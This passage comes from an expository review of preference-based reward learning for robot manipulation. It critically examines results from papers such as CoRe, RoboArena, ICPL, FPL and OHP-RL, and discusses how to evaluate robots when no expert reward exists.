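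The prior also reduced the number of queries needed. With 1,000 queries on the button-pressing task, the final success rate was 97.3% with both distances and 59% for PEBBLE. The prior helped much less when the teacher gave wrong answers. When the teacher reversed one answer in ten, the average success rate on that task was 33.4% with the prior and 18.4% without it, both far below the reference policy's 91.4%.

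These results don't show how much the preferences contributed, because a good prior might be enough. Cao and colleagues tested this by training on the priors alone. On the door-unlocking task, success never rose above 60%, but adding the learned correction raised it to 100%. On some of the other tasks, the two distances were enough for the robot to learn quickly without any preferences. A high score on those tasks is weak evidence that the learned part of the reward helps, just as it is on tasks where a trivial reward does well.

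### A prior with the wrong sign

Cao and colleagues also reversed the sign of the full prior, so that it rewarded keeping the arm away from the object and the object away from its target. SAC learned nothing useful from this reward alone. With the learned correction, the robot still reached a 100% success rate.

In the run Cao and colleagues examined, the reversed prior made up most of the total reward for the first 30,000 steps. By 50,000 steps, the total reward ranked nearly all pairs of clips correctly, and the correction soon outweighed the prior. They suggest that a reversed prior is still informative because the teacher consistently prefers clips in which it is low. The network receives the prior's value as an input, so it can learn to reward low values.

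The prior's small scale probably helped. Moving the hand 30 centimetres towards the object lowers the reversed prior by 0.3, while the correction can range from −1 to 1, so it can easily make up the difference. If the engineer had multiplied the prior by ten, the same movement would lower it by 3, more than the correction could add. The result shows that preferences can overcome a bad prior of modest size, which is a narrower finding than the headline claim.

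On the door-unlocking task, the robot with the reversed prior learned more slowly than PEBBLE, which had no prior. An engineer who isn't sure of the sign of a term would do better to leave it out.

### From simulation to a Franka arm

For a test on hardware, Cao and colleagues trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real Franka arm. The scripted teacher had answered all the queries, so the test shows how well the policies transfer and says nothing about learning from people. Each success rate covers three policies with 20 attempts each:

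| Task | Training steps | PEBBLE | With a prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a cube | 150,000 | 95% | 100% |
| Pushing a cube | 600,000 | 50% | 70% |
| Pushing a cube | 800,000 | 90% | 95% |
| Picking up a cube and moving it | 800,000 | 0% | 95% |

The last row is the strongest evidence for the method, since policies trained with PEBBLE never completed the task. For pushing and picking up, though, the prior was minus the distance between the hand and the cube, which is one of only two quantities in the expert reward that generated the answers. An engineer who faces a new task may not guess a prior so close to the expert reward. The table of real-world results also includes no policy trained on the expert reward, so it doesn't show how much room for improvement was left.

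### Letting language models write both parts

Ni and colleagues use the same split in CoRe but replace the engineer and the teacher with commercial AI models. The reward is the sum of a formula, which GPT-4.1 mini writes as code, and a correction that a neural network learns from images. Each part is limited to between −0.5 and 0.5, so neither can overwhelm the other.

Before training, CoRe chooses its first reward formula based on how well it leads to completing the task. During training, the language model periodically writes four new candidates, and CoRe keeps the formula that agrees with the largest share of the preferences collected so far. This takes far less computation than Eureka's approach, which would train a policy on each candidate and compare the results.

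The preferences come from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a vision-language model. It sees three frames from each of two short clips, and images of the task's start and end, then picks the better clip or declares the two incomparable. It also estimates how far the task has progressed in each frame, for example 0.3, 0.6 and 1. The network is trained to predict the preferences and to spread its reward over the steps of a clip in line with these estimates. This addresses the old problem that a preference between whole clips doesn't show which steps were good.

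With 500 labelled pairs per task, CoRe succeeded 99.0% of the time on the seven Meta-World tasks, nearly matching the dense reference's 99.3%. Both figures average three runs per task. Ni and colleagues sometimes call this "human-level" performance, although the comparison is with the benchmark's formula and no person performed the tasks.

Their ablations, in which they removed one part at a time, show where the score came from:

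| Reward | Average success on seven Meta-World tasks |
|---|---|
| First formula only | 53% |
| Formula after four rounds of revision | 83% |
| Learned correction only | 59% |
| Both parts | 99% |

The software chose the first formula without using the preferences, so that formula is a sensible baseline for measuring what they added. From that baseline, CoRe closed nearly the whole gap to the dense reference. On the button-pressing task, the revised formula alone succeeded 59.3% of the time and the correction alone 8.7%, but together they reached 100%.

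This worked even though the labels were poor. The vision-language model correctly picked the clip that came closer to completing the task in 51.5% of pairs, picked the wrong clip in 15.0%, and gave no preference for the rest. About 23% of the preferences it gave were therefore wrong, more than twice the error rate of B-Pref's Mistake teacher. The formula probably compensated for some of these errors, and many may have been on pairs in which both clips made similar progress, where a wrong label does less harm.

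On three tasks with soft materials or water, CoRe did better than the dense reference at straightening a rope (a return of 20.6 against 18.1) but worse at folding a cloth (−0.10 against −0.08) and moving a glass of water (−30.0 against −18.3). The sparse reference beat both on the cloth with −0.04, so the policy trained on the dense reward wasn't the upper bound there.

Like the one-legged walker, the hammering task shows that a policy can score well while behaving in an unwanted way. Ni and colleagues report that policies trained on the sparse reward sometimes drove in the nail with the hammer's handle. The success signal counts this as a success, although the task calls for using the head. Choosing formulas by preference is meant to prevent such shortcuts, but it works only if the vision-language model detects them and rates them lower.

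Ni and colleagues also ran their policies on a real UR5 arm, 20 times per task. CoRe opened a drawer in 90% of attempts, turned a dial in 70% and hammered in a nail in 80%, and it outperformed all six competing methods on each task. They didn't test policies trained on the benchmark's own rewards on the arm, so there is no ceiling to compare these results with.

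## Judging robots when no expert reward exists

Researchers developed preference learning for tasks whose reward nobody can write down, and these tasks have no expert-reward policy to serve as an upper bound. For example, when Merk and colleagues' drone flew a figure-eight without an expert reward, nobody could say what percentage of the best possible performance it had achieved. Without a reference policy, it is also harder to tell whether a failure is due to the reward, the training or the hardware.

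Researchers then have to measure the outcome directly, and they have several ways to do it:

| Measure | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | How often the robot finishes the job | How well it does the job |
| Blind votes between two policies | Which policy people prefer | Whether either policy is any good |
| Separate scores for speed, care and so on | Which aspects improved | How much each aspect matters |
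| Comparison with a policy that imitates demonstrations | Whether preferences added anything to the demonstrations | How much better a policy could be |
| Comparison with a policy trained on a sparse success reward | Whether preferences taught more than success alone | How much better a policy could be |

The last two comparisons provide a lower bound instead of an upper bound. *How to Peel with a Knife* (2026) uses a similar lower bound, comparing a robot peeling policy fine-tuned on people's judgements of peel quality with the same policy before fine-tuning.

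### Votes and progress scores

Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, collected both preference votes and progress scores. Evaluators at seven universities used the same type of robot arm but chose their own tasks and scenes. For each comparison, a server picked two of seven policies at random without revealing which ones. The evaluator ran both from closely matched starting positions, scored each one's progress from 0 to 100, and voted for the better one. Evaluators regularly gave two policies the same score but clearly preferred one, for instance because it moved faster or more confidently. Atreya and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both measures.

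Researchers can turn such votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, this time assigning a strength to each policy instead of a total reward to each clip. Atreya and colleagues add terms for the difficulty of the task, because a vote provides little information when a task is far too hard for both policies. Like learned rewards, these strengths have no natural zero, so a policy could win 90% of its votes and still fail most tasks if its rivals do worse. By contrast, a progress score of 100 means the robot completed the task.

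To check the ranking, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on the task from each of the 612 comparisons, for 4,284 attempts in total. About 100 votes were enough for a ranking close to the one based on average progress. However, this check uses progress as the standard, so if people preferred a policy because it was faster, their preference would count as an error. Scoring a human-taught robot by its return under an expert-designed reward has the same drawback.

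### Letting people choose between generated rewards

*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses people's choices to guide a language model that writes reward functions. It follows Eureka's loop, with six reward functions per round, but a person replaces the task metric. The person watches a video of each trained policy and picks the best and the worst. The language model then receives the reward functions for those two policies, data on how the functions' components changed during training, and a description of how earlier winners differed. It uses these to write six new functions.

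Each round takes nine comparisons, five to choose the best of six videos and four to choose the worst of the remaining five. After five rounds, the person picks the best of the five winners, which takes four more comparisons, so the whole procedure takes $5 \times 9 + 4 = 49$ queries.

Yu and colleagues first tested the method on nine Isaac Gym tasks that do have a metric. A scripted teacher picked the policies with the highest and lowest values of the metric. On five of the tasks, volunteers with no experience of them also did the picking:

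| Task | PEBBLE, 15,000 queries | No feedback | ICPL, scripted teacher | ICPL, people | Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, running | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 | 10.86 |
| Humanoid, running | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 | 9.06 |
| Shadow hand, turning an object | 0.25 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 | 11.53 |
| Allegro hand, turning an object | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 | 25.25 |
| Quadcopter, hovering at a point | −0.231 | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 | −0.023 |

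Yu and colleagues conclude that ICPL needs at least 30 times fewer queries than methods such as PEBBLE, but preferences explain only part of this advantage. The "no feedback" column gives the score of the best of 30 reward functions that the language model wrote without learning how any of them had performed. These scores beat PEBBLE with 15,000 queries on all five tasks. Feedback contributes only the smaller difference between "no feedback" and ICPL. That difference is uncertain because each figure is the best of five experiments, which varied widely. On the ant task, the standard deviation was 2.35 without feedback and 1.69 with the scripted teacher.

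Yu and colleagues call Eureka an "approximate upper bound" because its language model receives the metric's values, while ICPL's does not. With the scripted teacher, ICPL beat Eureka on four of the nine tasks and tied on three. This is not very surprising, since both methods use the metric to choose the best reward in each round.

Human choices led to higher scores than no feedback on all five tasks, though only barely for the humanoid and the Allegro hand. The human experiments used GPT-4o, whereas the scores without feedback came from an older version of GPT-4. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to the newer model.

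The metric also made it possible to catch the volunteers' mistakes. In one experiment, a volunteer judged the humanoids' speed by how quickly they left the picture. Two humanoids ran in slightly different directions, and the volunteer chose the one that scored 4.52 over the one that scored 5.94. The rewards still improved in later rounds, and the last policy the volunteer chose scored 6.98. Yu and colleagues left out a four-legged robot that had to follow random commands, because viewers couldn't tell from a video whether it was obeying.

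### Seventeen votes out of twenty

Yu and colleagues then gave ICPL a task that had no metric, "to make humanoid jump like a real human". Most generated rewards produced a robot that lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. In the first round, the volunteer instead chose a robot that tried to jump with both legs but never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot bent both legs and lowered its upper body before jumping.

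Rewarding height off the ground would have ruled out the volunteer's first choice. Yu and colleagues report that when the one-legged jump won a round, later rounds improved little. This obvious expert reward would therefore have been a poor guide to the task and a poor upper bound.

For the evaluation, 20 new volunteers watched two videos in random order, one from ICPL and one from a baseline, and 17 preferred ICPL's. If each person had chosen by tossing a coin, the chance of at least 17 votes for ICPL would be

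$$\frac{1140 + 190 + 20 + 1}{2^{20}} \approx 0.0013$$

where the four numbers on top count the ways to get 17, 18, 19 and 20 votes. The chance of a result this lopsided in either direction is about 0.003. A 95% confidence interval for the share of similar people who would prefer ICPL's video runs from about 62% to 97%. This is strong evidence that most such people prefer one video to the other.

The volunteers' votes are weak evidence that ICPL is the better method, because the volunteers apparently all judged the same two videos. Suppose two equally good methods each have a 50% chance of ending with a good jump. In a quarter of such comparisons, the first method produces a good jump and the second a bad one, and nearly everyone votes for the first. More voters wouldn't help, so researchers would need videos from several independent runs of each method.

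The baseline also limits the conclusion. In each of five baseline experiments, the language model wrote 36 reward functions without feedback on how they had performed, and a volunteer picked the best video at the end. People made selections for both methods, but only ICPL used their choices to improve its rewards along the way. The vote suggests that this guidance helped, but it doesn't show whether ICPL would beat PEBBLE or an engineer who spent the same time adjusting a reward by hand.

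Without an expert reward as an upper bound, the vote also doesn't show how close the robot came to jumping like a person. ICPL's jump could be clumsy and still win 17 votes against a worse one. Researchers could add a third video, in which the same simulated body reproduces the recorded movements of a human jump. If voters often preferred the robot's jump to the recorded one, that would support the stronger claim that the robot jumps like a person. Even so, the vote measures what Yu and colleagues set out to achieve, which a score based on height wouldn't.

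### Asking about speed and care separately

When a person votes for the better of two clips of a robot, that single vote combines everything they care about. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, give the example of a robot putting toast on a plate. In one clip it uses its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in the other it uses a spatula but drops the toast. People may disagree about which clip is better overall, but they would agree about which is more hygienic.

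Their method, FPL, therefore collects a separate preference for each of several *axes*, such as speed, smoothness or hygiene. A reward network takes the axis name as an extra input and learns from these preferences with the usual Bradley–Terry formula, so the same recording can score high on speed and low on hygiene. The policy then learns to imitate all the recordings, with each recording's scores included in the policy's instructions. When the robot is in use, the researchers put high scores in the instructions, and the policy produces the kind of behaviour that scored high in the recordings.

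For the toast task, annotators named the axes themselves. They compared 295 pairs of recordings and used 41 different labels. On the other three real tasks, the researchers had set the axes in advance. Those tasks were setting a table, folding a pair of shorts and putting a cube in a particular bowl. The success rates were:

| Method | Table | Toast | Shorts | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
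| Imitating demonstrations | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Imitating demonstrations and successful attempts | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| One overall preference per pair, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| One overall preference per pair, more pairs | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| FPL | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

For the fourth row, the researchers collected more pairs so that the method had about as many answers as FPL. They didn't do this for the shorts because it would have taken too long.

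FPL's lead of 38 percentage points is on the four real tasks alone, over the policy that also imitates successful attempts and so learns from a sparse success signal. The abstract describes it as an improvement over sparse-reward and binary-preference methods across those four tasks and two simulated ones. On a simulated task of putting two objects in the right boxes, FPL succeeded 84% of the time and the overall-preference method 79%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

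The cube task also favours FPL by design. It tests whether a user can choose which of three bowls the finished policy uses. The other methods offered no way to do this, so they mostly did about as well as guessing. Without this task, FPL still has a large lead, averaging 73% against 40% for the best alternative.

The robots made about 20 attempts per task with each policy. If a scorer had marked each attempt at setting the table as a pass or a fail, 20 attempts could have given 90% or 95%, but not 94%. The standard error would also have been about 5 points, not the 2 that the paper reports. The scorers therefore probably gave partial credit, perhaps for each item in the right place. The paper doesn't say who scored the attempts or whether they knew which policy was running. This matters for a task like folding shorts, where someone has to judge whether the result is neat enough.

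A success rate also leaves out much of what the annotators judged. The real-robot comparison has no separate scores for smoothness, hygiene or damage, so it doesn't show whether FPL improved them. Torne and colleagues did measure speed in a simulation where a robot places a nut on one of two pegs. All the demonstrations for the right-hand peg were slow, but some for the left-hand peg were fast. FPL took an average of 253 steps to place the nut on the right-hand peg, while learning from overall preferences took 392 with the same number of answers. This is good evidence that separate axes let a policy combine a speed and a target that never occurred together in the demonstrations.

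These success rates measure the whole system, not just the learned reward. In the simulated task with two objects, Torne and colleagues also used FPL's reward model with a different way of training the policy, and success fell from 84% to 18%. The learned reward may therefore not be the reason FPL fails to fold the shorts in 45% of attempts. A reference policy trained on a good expert reward would help to find out, but a reward for neatly folded shorts is difficult to write. The success rates do show that the robot folds shorts more often with FPL than with competing methods, which a high return under a poor reward formula would not show.

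### Corrections as preferences

*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) obtains preferences from human corrections instead of queries. A person watches a real Franka arm as it learns and takes over when it does something unwanted. Each correction counts as a preference for the person's action over the one the policy had proposed. Training moves the policy towards the person's action and away from its own. The strength of this adjustment varies with the situation and is greatest where the person's action still has a higher estimated value than the policy's.

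The arm also receives a sparse reward of 1 when an image classifier detects success. Mo and colleagues compared their method with five others that use human corrections, then tested the finished policies without human help:

| Method | Use of corrections | Press bell | Push ball | Move sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Imitates them, without a reward | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HACO | Learns values from them, without the success reward | 0% | 6% | 4% |
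| HIL-SERL | Adds them to the training data | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| PVP* | Adjusts value estimates | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| SILRI | Keeps the policy close to them | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | Treats them as preferences | 100% | 70% | 68% |

Mo and colleagues' method substantially outperforms every baseline on the ball, but on the sandbag it leads SILRI by only two percentage points, although they claim a substantial lead on both. The paper doesn't give the number of test attempts, but every percentage is even, which would fit 50 attempts per policy. The lead on the sandbag would then be a single attempt. The 24-point lead on the ball would be about 2.5 standard errors, so it is probably real for these particular policies.

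A success rate can miss unsafe movement, as in the bell task. The arm should press the bell from above, because a push from the side can tip it over. Mo and colleagues show a policy trained without preferences moving sideways near the bell, while theirs comes down from above. Three methods succeeded every time, so the evidence for safer movement comes from these example paths. Because the arm records forces at its hand, they could have measured this directly by reporting the sideways force for each method.

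They also tracked how often the person intervened during training, and interventions became less frequent over time. Intervention frequency is a reasonable measure of whether the robot does what its operator wants, and it requires no formula. It works best if the operator doesn't know which method is running, since someone who expects a method to work may wait longer before taking over.

OHP-RL doesn't learn a reward from preferences, so its results are evidence about how to use corrections, not about how good a learned reward is. The success reward contributes a lot, since success on the bell task fell from 100% to 34% when Mo and colleagues removed reinforcement learning on that reward. They did not report a policy trained on the success reward without corrections, which would have shown how much the corrections added.

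A 70% success rate on the ball also doesn't show how much room for improvement is left, because friction makes the ball's path hard to predict. The operator could steer the arm through the same test to provide a rough reference, but not a true upper bound, since a trained policy might be steadier than a person with a 3D mouse.
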